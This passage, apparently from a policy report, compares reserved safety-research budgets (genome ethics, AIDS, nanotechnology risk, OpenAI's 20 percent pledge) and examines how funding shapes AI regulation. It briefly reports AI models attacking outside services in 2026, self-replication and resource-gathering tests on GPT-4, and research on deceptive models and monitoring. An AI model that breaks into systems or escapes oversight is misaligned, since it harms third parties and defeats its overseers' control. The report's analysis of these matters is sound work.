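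Defenders of the reserve point to laws against genetic discrimination. A task force of the programme argued in 1993 that health coverage shouldn't depend on a person's genes. Congress restricted the use of genetic information by group health insurers in 1996, and in 2008 it passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which covers health insurance and employment. But the act came 13 years after the first such bill, and it still doesn't cover life insurance. The reserve probably gave legislators better material, but it doesn't seem to have made them act sooner, and it is hard to see how a research budget could have.

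### Ten percent for AIDS

From the early 1990s until 2015, the NIH gave about a tenth of its budget to AIDS research, or about $3 billion a year by the end. This share was an understanding between the NIH and Congress, unlike the genome share, which was set by statute.

AIDS research kept its tenth of the NIH budget for more than 20 years partly because the NIH had an Office of AIDS Research that was responsible for it. The 1993 law that fixed the genome share also gave this office the job of planning the AIDS budget across all the NIH's institutes. Well-organised patients and their allies watched the total. It also helped that Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, so AIDS researchers could keep their tenth while every other field also got more.

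The money produced research that changed medical practice. In one large NIH trial, published in 2011, some people with HIV started treatment at once and others waited until their immune systems had weakened. Of the 28 new infections that researchers traced to a partner in the trial, 27 were in the group that waited. Treatment guidelines moved towards treating everyone early. The trial could have been funded without a fixed share, but a fixed share made long and expensive studies easier to plan.

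By then the reasons for the figure had weakened. Effective drugs had arrived in the mid-1990s, and by 2014 HIV was the underlying cause of fewer than 7,000 American deaths a year, against more than 600,000 for heart disease. The NIH's budget had grown little since 2003, so guaranteeing a tenth for AIDS left less for research on other diseases, as their supporters pointed out. The NIH also found that some of the projects it counted as AIDS research were only weakly related to the disease. A quota gives an institute a reason to accept a general study of the immune system as AIDS research because the applicant has added a page about HIV.

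In August 2015 the NIH published a list of AIDS research priorities, including prevention, better treatments and a cure. In December its director, Francis Collins, announced that the agency would drop the 10 percent rule and fund projects according to those priorities. The AIDS research budget stayed at roughly $3 billion while the NIH's total budget grew, so its share fell to about 7 percent by 2023.

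The NIH kept the same percentage for AIDS research while the disease went from nearly always fatal to treatable. People who would set spending by its expected benefit can fairly cite this as an argument against fixed shares. But keeping the percentage fixed also protected AIDS research from sudden cuts, which is what supporters of a minimum safety share want.

### Four answers for nanotechnology

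Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. Particles that small can get into cells, and some can cross from the blood into the brain, so by the early 2000s scientists wanted to know whether the new materials were toxic. Like AI developers today, the US government was paying both for the technology and for research on its dangers, and critics judged how seriously it took those dangers by the share of the money spent studying them.

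The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinated the work of 25 federal agencies, reported that $37.7 million of the $1.3 billion spent on nanotechnology research in fiscal 2006 went to research on environmental, health and safety risks. The $37.7 million covers only projects whose "primary purpose" was to understand and address those risks.

*Nanotechnology* (2008), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, tested that figure. The auditors looked at five agencies that accounted for 96 percent of the reported spending on risk research. Working independently of one another, they judged every project from its abstract or grant application. They then asked the agencies about the doubtful ones and changed their minds when an agency had a good answer. They concluded that 22 of 119 projects, worth about $7 million, were not primarily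 about the risks of nanotechnology.

Many of the 22 projects were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect chemical and biological hazards. These are environmental and safety projects in the ordinary sense, but they treated nanotechnology as the remedy and did little to examine whether it does harm. Officials told the auditors that they had put the projects under risk research because no other category fitted better. They also had no guidance on how to divide a project that covered several topics. About a fifth of the money was therefore mislabelled, even though no agency had a legal minimum to meet.

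The official total also left out relevant research by agencies that don't normally fund research, and relevant projects with a different main purpose. For example, a study of using nanoparticles to deliver a drug might also show whether the particles are toxic.

Andrew Maynard, a scientist who had coordinated nanotechnology safety research at a federal agency, used a stricter test. He and his colleagues at the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a Washington policy group, assessed published projects by their relevance to possible harm. In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* (Maynard, 2008), his testimony to a House committee, he estimated that about $13 million went to highly relevant research in 2006. The Initiative had by then claimed five times as much for risk-related research in general.

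| What counts as risk research, fiscal 2006 | Amount | Share of $1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Anything related to risk (official claim, as Maynard describes it) | About $65 million | 5% |
| Projects mainly about risk (official report) | $37.7 million | 3% |
| The same, without the 22 projects the auditors rejected | About $31 million | 2.4% |
| Projects highly relevant to risk (Maynard's recount) | About $13 million | 1% |

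For the same year's spending, an official defending the government could cite 5 percent and a critic could cite 1 percent. If the minimum had been 2.5 percent, the government would have met it by its own count but not by the auditors'.

Maynard asked Congress for a minimum of 10 percent, with at least $50 million a year for targeted research. He had argued for the $50 million since 2006. Unlike the one-third figure for AI, it came from an assessment of specific, urgent research needs, and he warned that it shouldn't become "a general pot of money". The rest of the 10 percent would pay for exploratory work under a government-wide strategy, with a coordinator who had some authority over funding.

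Ten percent of $1.3 billion is $130 million, ten times what Maynard thought the government was spending on highly relevant research. The agencies probably could not have found that much good work in a year or two. Maynard's strategy and coordinator were meant to help with this, but a government that adopted the percentage without them would probably have got more projects like the 22.

Congress never adopted the minimum. The House passed a version of the bill in 2008, but the Senate didn't. Reported risk spending rose anyway, to $90 million or about 5 percent of nanotechnology funding in 2010, according to a 2012 GAO audit. The auditors couldn't tell whether 18 percent of the 2010 projects they reviewed were mainly about risk. They had rejected the same share of 2006 projects (22 of 119). In both audits they blamed a lack of detailed guidance, which they had asked the White House science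 office to improve in 2008.

The two audits may not have used identical tests. But if doubtful projects took up 18 percent of the money in 2010, about $74 million was clearly for risk research, compared with about $31 million in 2006. The increase was real even if every doubtful project was mislabelled. A count with a steady error can therefore show a trend even if it is too rough to enforce a minimum.

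Some of the research reached policy. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, one of the five audited agencies, recommended workplace exposure limits for very fine titanium dioxide in 2011 and for carbon nanotubes in 2013, though neither limit binds employers. Years of published criticism may have pushed up the share spent on safety, but it may also have risen because the field was maturing and more products were reaching shops.

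### OpenAI's 20 percent

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged to devote "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. A new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was the company's "chief basic research bet", though OpenAI expected other teams to contribute. OpenAI said this work would add to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

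The sentence leaves out how much compute OpenAI had secured and when the 20 percent would arrive. Suppose OpenAI had 10,000 chips in July 2023. It could reserve 2,000 of them for all four years, for a total of 8,000 chip-years. It could instead provide 5 percent each year, for a total of 2,000 chip-years, or 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth.

The team didn't know which reading of the 20 percent promise was meant. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, that it never came close to 20 percent on any reading. The team got its compute from the ordinary budget, which managers reset every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published some research, including an experiment on getting a weaker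 model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

All the sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about when the trouble began. Most said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost the standing to argue for chips. One said it began when the team did. OpenAI didn't comment. The sources agreed with one another and with Leike on the main point, so the Superalignment team probably got far less than 20 percent. The sources were less likely to know how much compute other teams spent on related work.

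OpenAI later described the pledge differently. In July 2024 five U.S. senators asked the company whether it would honour the commitment and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources went to safety research. OpenAI replied that it was keeping the promise and that the promise had always covered safety work across the company. It did not give a current percentage. Altman repeated this account in a post quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024).

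| Date and speaker | 20 percent of what | For what |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, OpenAI's announcement | Compute "secured to date", over four years | Superintelligence alignment |
| July 2024, the senators' question | "Its computing resources" | Research on AI safety |
| July 2024, OpenAI's reply | Computing resources it had secured, over several years | Safety work across the company |
| August 2024, Altman's post | "The computing resources" | "Safety efforts across the entire company" |

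The purpose became much broader in a year. If "safety efforts" include making ChatGPT refuse harmful requests, OpenAI can count toward the 20 percent work that its announcement had promised in addition to it. Altman's post also left out the date, which made the 20 percent sound like a share of all OpenAI's compute, a far larger promise than the original.

The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI could still keep the literal promise with a small share of its compute. If its capacity has kept tripling every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did up to 2025, a capacity of 10,000 chips in July 2023 would have grown to the equivalent of 270,000 by July 2026. Supplying all 8,000 chip-years in the final year would take about 3 percent of that capacity, or less than 1 percent under the 5-percent-a-year reading. But the goal was to solve the problem within four years, and compute supplied in the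 final year would come too late for most of the experiments it was meant to support.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any accounting of the pledge since. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also gives a figure of 20 percent, but for monitoring models at work, which takes roughly that share of the computing the models use while being monitored. Monitoring $5 billion worth of model use would therefore cost about $1 billion, which is a large safety expense but isn't research. The post says that the company is investing "aggressively" in alignment research but gives no amount.

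OpenAI's more recent proposals are about results. *People must remain in control of the future* suggests that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each new level of capability, and that the first test should be whether people can still monitor the models.

### Why some shares held

| | Genome ethics | AIDS research | Nanotechnology risk | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
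| Minimum | 5%, in law | 10%, by custom | None | 20%, by promise |
| Base | Published budget | Published budget | Published budget | Undisclosed |
| Who directed the money | A dedicated programme | A dedicated office, with the institutes | Each agency separately | Company management, every quarter |
| Outside check | Congress | Congress | Two audits | None |
| Outcome | Still in force | Dropped after more than 20 years | Reported share rose from 3% to 5% | Team disbanded after 10 months |

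There are only four cases, and their features tend to occur together, so nobody can say how much each feature contributed. Still, control over the money looks especially important. The genome programme had its own budget to award, and the AIDS office planned spending across the NIH. The Superalignment team had to ask for chips from the same managers who supplied the product teams, and it needed a senior ally to get them. A company that wanted its promise to survive a change of leadership could give its safety researchers a fixed block of chips that nobody else may schedule.

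Outside auditors need the power to do more than recommend changes. The nanotechnology auditors found the same fault twice because recommending changes was all they could do. Under a legal minimum, their findings would have had consequences, and even small errors would have mattered. If a frontier developer reported 6 percent of its compute as safety research and had mislabelled projects at the rate found in 2006, the true figure would be 4.9 percent, just below a 5 percent minimum. The company would then put its effort into arguing about individual projects. The AI Futures Project's publication rule is meant to avoid that argument.

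Genome ethics was easier to separate from other research than AI safety is. A survey of patients' attitudes to testing is obviously not gene sequencing, so an official could easily tell which budget it belonged to. AIDS research overlapped with the rest of immunology, and nanotechnology risk research overlapped with environmental science, and in both cases weakly related projects were counted. AI safety research overlaps with capability research at least as much, and companies have more to gain than a federal agency did from counting loosely related work as safety.

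A public budget also lets outsiders calculate the share because they know the total. They could divide $37.7 million by $1.3 billion, but they couldn't check OpenAI's 20 percent even if the company published its safety spending, because they don't know the total. A minimum for companies would have to require them to report their total compute to a regulator.

Whether a reserved share works also depends on how fast the field can absorb money. The genome programme grew over a decade from a couple of million dollars a year, and its escape clause let the NIH fall short of 5 percent rather than fund bad proposals. A one-third minimum for a company that now spends 6 percent would require a much faster increase. A similar escape clause would help, but it worked at the NIH because scientists from outside the agency reviewed the proposals. An AI company that reviewed its own safety proposals could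 reject them and use the chips for other work.

Experience with the AIDS share suggests that a minimum for safety research should have a review date. Congress or a regulator could set the minimum for, say, five years and then decide it again on the evidence, so that it wouldn't stay in place after the reasons for it had gone. Companies could use each review to lobby for a lower minimum, so the period would have to be long enough for safety teams to finish what they start.

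## How funding shapes regulation

To restrict dangerous AI models, a government has to be able to recognise them, and it mostly relies on tests that somebody else paid to develop. Funders of safety research can therefore influence the law without lobbying for it. The law also influences funding, because a testing requirement makes companies pay for more testing.

### From a test to a law

Suppose a law requires extra security for any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The regulator needs a trial to measure that help, because otherwise it has only opinions to rely on. In an uplift trial, one group of volunteers attempts a harmless stand-in for the task with the model, and another group attempts it without the model. If 40 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second succeed, the regulator can consider whether a 15-point difference is too much.

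Foundations paid for some of the earliest work on tests for dangerous capabilities. Open Philanthropy lists grants of $265,000 and $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* (2022) describes the larger grant as general support over two years, so part of it probably went to theoretical work. In early 2023 the center's evaluations team, which later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources. Longview Philanthropy gave the team $220,000 in 2023. According to Giving What We Can, a group that advises donors, Longview saw METR as one of the most direct ways to affect AI governance, because rules could require strong guarantees for any model that failed its tests.

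METR proposed in 2023 that companies should decide in advance which capabilities would make them add safeguards or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) follows the idea from company policies into law:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | A company pilots the first such policy |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at the Seoul AI summit to publish one; four more join later |
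| July 2025 | The EU code of practice, in Measure 4.1, requires signatories to define risk tiers based on capabilities |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53, in section 22757.12, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess capability thresholds |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, with similar duties |
| July 2026 | Illinois adds a yearly outside audit |

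The code requires the tiers to be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The EU was also the first to make governments require evaluations of general-purpose models, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025).

The three early grants total about $1.7 million, but that money alone doesn't explain these laws. Researchers led by Google DeepMind published their own proposal for testing models for extreme risks in 2023, so the idea would probably have spread without the grants. Much larger sums came only after companies had begun to adopt it. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for dangerous-capability evaluations, including about $17 million for METR.

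The main American threshold is based on the computation used to train a model, not on a capability test. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which a company can count without any safety research. Most state bills still use that number as their reference point, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Foundation money may have helped here too. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, another think tank, had played a key role in the order, in a year when RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy.

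Legislators also acted before tests for dangerous capabilities were ready. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for combining such tests, describes the existing ones as limited to one capability, tied to one company or impossible to merge into a single profile. California avoided this problem by letting each developer define its own thresholds. Research funding seems to have given legislators a template more than a reliable test. Under that template, a company names its thresholds and promises to act on them.

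Company safety frameworks offer weaker protection against dangers that nobody can measure yet. OpenAI's framework has a separate category for capabilities that "need more research and threat modeling before they can be measured" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). For these, OpenAI promises further study rather than safeguards at a set threshold. Of the 12 company policies that METR compared, 11 cover chemical or biological weapons, but only three name loss of control or misalignment as a separate risk. This may be because weapons risks are easier to test for, or because a biological weapon is easier to explain to a board or a legislature.

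The companies' promises to publish became law much more easily than their promises to halt development. Eight of the 12 policies include conditions for halting development. But a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down was among the most controversial parts of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and CSIS finds no such requirement in the newer state bills.

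### What a budget lets a regulator see

A regulator with little money can reach a different conclusion about a model than a well-funded one would. In a hypothetical test, a model breaks into a practice network in 5 percent of attempts when each attempt may use $10 of computing, and in 60 percent when each may use $1,000. An institute that can afford only the $10 test would report that the model is weak at hacking. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute warned about this problem in July 2026 and added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

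In her critique of OpenAI's federal proposal, Khan considers the computing for evaluations comparatively cheap and expects expert pay and classified computing costs to be the tighter limits. But how affordable the computing is depends on the evaluator's budget. A thousand attempts at $1,000 each would cost $1 million, which is trivial for a frontier developer but a tenth of what Congress gives the American centre in a year.

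That centre, called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence since autumn 2026, has a budget about an eighth the size of its British counterpart's.

| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Roughly 100 in May 2026 | No permanent leader in November 2026 |
| Access before release | Yes | Yes, by agreement with five developers |
| Published tests | Regular research and test results | Stopped publishing by August 2026 |

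The centre and the British institute, UK AISI, differ least in their access to models. The centre has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. UK AISI has more people to use its access. It claims more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and got models to give instructions for chemical and biological weapons.

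The American centre published tests when it had the staff and permission. In a letter about its future, Senator Budd (2026) cited its September 2025 evaluation, which found shortcomings and risks in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that planned dismissals at the centre's parent agency would gut the centre itself. The agency has since lost more than 700 positions, according to CyberScoop (2026), and its information technology laboratory lost about 89 people, leaving 289.

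The Institute for Progress concludes that the centre can't properly do the work the government's AI plan assigns it. This is the clearest claim that a funding shortfall has limited oversight, but it is based on an estimate of what the tasks would cost. There doesn't seem to be a public list of models or dangers that the centre left untested for lack of money.

The US centre for AI safety probably stopped publishing for reasons other than money. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, that the next resigned after a few months, and that staff now report informally to the White House. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money. A larger budget would pay for more tests but wouldn't ensure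 that the results were published.

Congress may still increase the budget. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would provide $20 million a year, according to FedScoop, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million.

Capacity would matter even more under a law with deadlines. If a centre has four teams and each takes six weeks to evaluate a model, it can finish about 35 evaluations a year. If developers release 50 covered models in that year, 15 will reach the public unevaluated. Under OpenAI's proposal those releases would be legal, so Congress could weaken the requirement by keeping the centre small. Khan suggests extending the deadline in such cases instead of giving automatic permission. Even with a generous budget, evaluation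 has limits. According to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, British evaluations still tend to lag behind deployment, and some risks appear only once people are using a system.

### Who chooses the questions

Academics advise governments on AI, and many of them take money from the companies those governments might regulate. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Abdalla and Abdalla examined AI professors at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They compared this funding with that of the tobacco industry, which for decades paid for academic research to help its public image and identify friendly scientists.

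The study shows that the money is widespread. It doesn't compare what funded and unfunded professors conclude about the same question, so it can't show how much the money changes their conclusions. Such influence would also be hard to detect, because a professor can report every result honestly and still choose topics that a sponsor likes.

Evaluators outside universities have a similar problem. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but the companies give it large amounts of free model access, which it uses. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has acknowledged that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave the free access as an example. A company that disliked a report could end that access. METR also receives money from the British institute and has a contract with the European AI Office to help assess loss-of-control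 risks. Regulators in two jurisdictions therefore rely partly on an organisation whose early funders cared most about extreme risks.

The best-known dispute about foundation money concerns AI fellows in Washington. In October 2023, Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics thought the fellows would steer policy towards extinction risks and licensing, which could protect leading companies from competitors. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so it had ties to a company that stood to gain.

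Open Philanthropy responded that Horizon runs its programme independently. Horizon maintains that host offices choose the fellows and direct their work. Congress has passed no law on frontier models in the three years since. States have passed such laws, but Horizon's fellows mostly don't work there. The reporting showed that one foundation had unusual access, but it didn't trace any provision of a law to a fellow.

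Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made a broader charge in March 2023, when they replied to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that money for extreme risks and a focus on imagined future systems were drawing attention away from exploited workers and existing biased software. Bengio and his co-authors reject the idea that one must choose between addressing present and future harms.

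*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which already concerned them more. That is good evidence about public opinion, but a legislature is different because its time is limited. A committee that spends a month on extinction risk has a month less for hiring software.

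The laws give some support to the charge that foundations have narrowed the definition of safety. CSIS finds that the American frontier bills cover only very large harms, while the EU code also covers threats to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation. But foundations may not be the main reason for the narrower definition. Khan observes that OpenAI's proposal leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud, the harms behind most AI regulation and most of its continuing costs for companies. A company can therefore gain from a narrow definition of safety even if it has no ties to a foundation.

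She also worries about who will design the measures of self-improving AI that OpenAI wants the law to rely on. The federal centre would formally be in charge, but it would work with the companies and use their data. If the measures were lenient, a strict law would have little effect. A government can reduce this risk by paying for its own measures, but governments also steer research. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026), the centre's parent agency, listed five focus areas, none of which mentioned loss of control: adoption of AI, the international environment, competition with China, secure deployment and protection from adversaries.

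### Promises offered in place of rules

Tobacco companies are the classic example of an industry offering research in place of regulation. In January 1954 they announced in full-page newspaper advertisements that they would fund research into smoking and health. Congress didn't require warning labels until 1965. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had used their research programme to maintain doubt about harms they knew were real.

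No case as clear has come to light in AI. The closest involves voluntary testing rather than research money. In August 2025, when California was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked the governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. Under that proposal, a company could have satisfied a binding state law through a federal agreement it was free to end. The governor signed SB 53 the next month without making such agreements a general substitute for complying with the law.

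Companies have had more success changing what the rules contain. Early versions of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluations, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Removing these requirements probably spared companies more trouble than any promise to fund research would have.

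Some companies have backed both voluntary measures and legislation. Anthropic had a safety policy from 2023 and endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The law went further in one respect than Anthropic's proposal for national rules, which CSIS found had no requirement to secure a model against theft. Anthropic still had good commercial reasons to support SB 53, because the law mostly required what the company was already doing and would make its competitors do the same.

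OpenAI's position in 2026 is more mixed. In its federal proposal, the company accepts mandatory evaluations, which are a real burden for developers, but in return it wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks.

So far, voluntary safety work has done more to enable legislation than to prevent it. Legislators copied company policies because the policies already existed and companies could hardly call them impossible to follow. Legislators may also have accepted weaker rules than they would otherwise have written. CSIS observes that the more ambitious state bills failed and those close to industry practice passed.

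### Rules that make companies spend

A company that has to report serious incidents within 72 hours needs a way to notice them. It might install software that records what its AI agents do, but nobody can read millions of records, so the company then has a reason to fund research on automated monitoring. An audit can have a similar effect if it finds that the company monitors only 60 percent of the agents it claims to monitor. Both requirements make it cheaper for the company to spend on safety than to go without, even though neither sets a budget.

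Jaffe and Palmer's *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997) found that when the cost of complying with pollution rules rose by 10 percent in American manufacturing industries, research spending later rose by about 1.5 percent. The study found little sign of more patents, so the extra research may not have produced many new inventions. The 1.5 percent figure covers all research, not just research on pollution.

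Liability can increase research too, but only up to a point. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that moderate liability costs were associated with more product research and very high costs with less. A manufacturer facing moderate costs has a reason to make its product safer, but it may stop making the product if the costs are high enough.

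Bengio and his co-authors expect liability for AI harms to create "much-needed incentives to invest in safety", but nobody has measured the effect. Liability works poorly for the largest harms. If an accident causes $2 trillion of damage and the company is worth $500 billion, bankruptcy limits its loss to a quarter of the damage, and it will tend to spend on safety as though the accident were a quarter as bad. Reporting and audit duties don't depend on whether the company could pay for the damage.

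Current American rules may not have increased spending much at the leading developers, because those companies adopted their safety policies before the rules took effect. The effect should be larger at companies that do less safety work. The 2025 AI Safety Index, which CSIS cites, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. If a law required the other four to run such tests, and each spent $20 million a year on them, total spending would rise by $80 million a year. Compliance would be easy to check, since the tests would appear in the companies' published reports.

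Regulation also affects companies' choice of research. Delaney and colleagues examined whether reputation, regulation and better products gave companies reasons to work on each type of safety research. Rules requiring companies to explain AI decisions, for example, could encourage research on how models reach them. The researchers expected company incentives to stay weak in three neglected areas: building small deceptive models to study, studying the dangers of AI systems interacting, and designing systems to be safe from the start.

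A developer can comply with every current state law without spending anything on those areas. Legislators who want that research have to require it directly or pay for it from public funds. Foundations can also fund it, but that gives their interests more weight.

### What explains the laws of 2025 and 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 can't have prompted most of these laws. California and New York enacted theirs in 2025, and Illinois legislators had approved theirs by June 2026, before OpenAI's models attacked outside services in July. No AI catastrophe had happened in any of the three states.

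Funding explains what the laws contain better than it explains where they passed. Any legislator can read METR's research, but as of June 2026 Michigan and Massachusetts had similar bills and hadn't passed them, so something else must account for the difference, such as a determined sponsor or weaker opposition. CSIS attributes the similarity of the rules to the same experts, companies and campaign groups working on several of them at once, and notes that the same philanthropists funded some of the groups. Foundation money may therefore have mattered more by keeping those people in the field than by producing any one finding.

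Two weeks after signing SB 53, California's governor signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, AI products that people talk to as friends. Parents had blamed chatbots for the deaths of teenagers, and some had sued. The foundations had spent little on that danger, and there was no long effort to develop tests for it. Public harm was enough to produce SB 243, while a funded body of experts and a committed sponsor were enough to help produce SB 53.

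A new capability can also have some of the effect of an incident. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because the model could find thousands of software flaws. Within weeks, the White House was considering reviewing the most capable models before release, which it had never done under this president. However, the order it issued in June made participation voluntary.

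Elections seem to explain more of what happened in Washington. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, although the research behind it hadn't changed. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (Vedomosti, 2026) reports that House Republicans hope to pass their own AI bill before the Democratic majority takes over on 3 January 2027. Companies and their investors also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026, more than METR's share of the 2024 grant.

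Comparing countries could help separate these causes. The World Internet Conference has assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, and fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. A researcher could add yearly spending on safety research, the dates of serious incidents and changes of government, then check which usually came before a new rule. The sample would be small, and any EU members in it shouldn't count as separate cases because they share one AI Act. Rich countries may also fund more research and pass more rules, which would make funding look more influential than it is.

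Comparing risk areas within one country avoids that last problem. Work on loss of control has had generous foundation funding but has no accepted test, while tests for cyberattacks are much further along. If advocacy matters most, rules on the two should be about equally strict, but if legislators need tests, the cyber rules should become stricter first. The 2027 state sessions will be the first full ones since the summer's incidents, which mostly involved AI agents breaking into other systems. Many new cyber rules that year could therefore be due to either the tests or the incidents. Rules on biological risks would be more informative, because tests there are also fairly advanced but no comparable incident has occurred.
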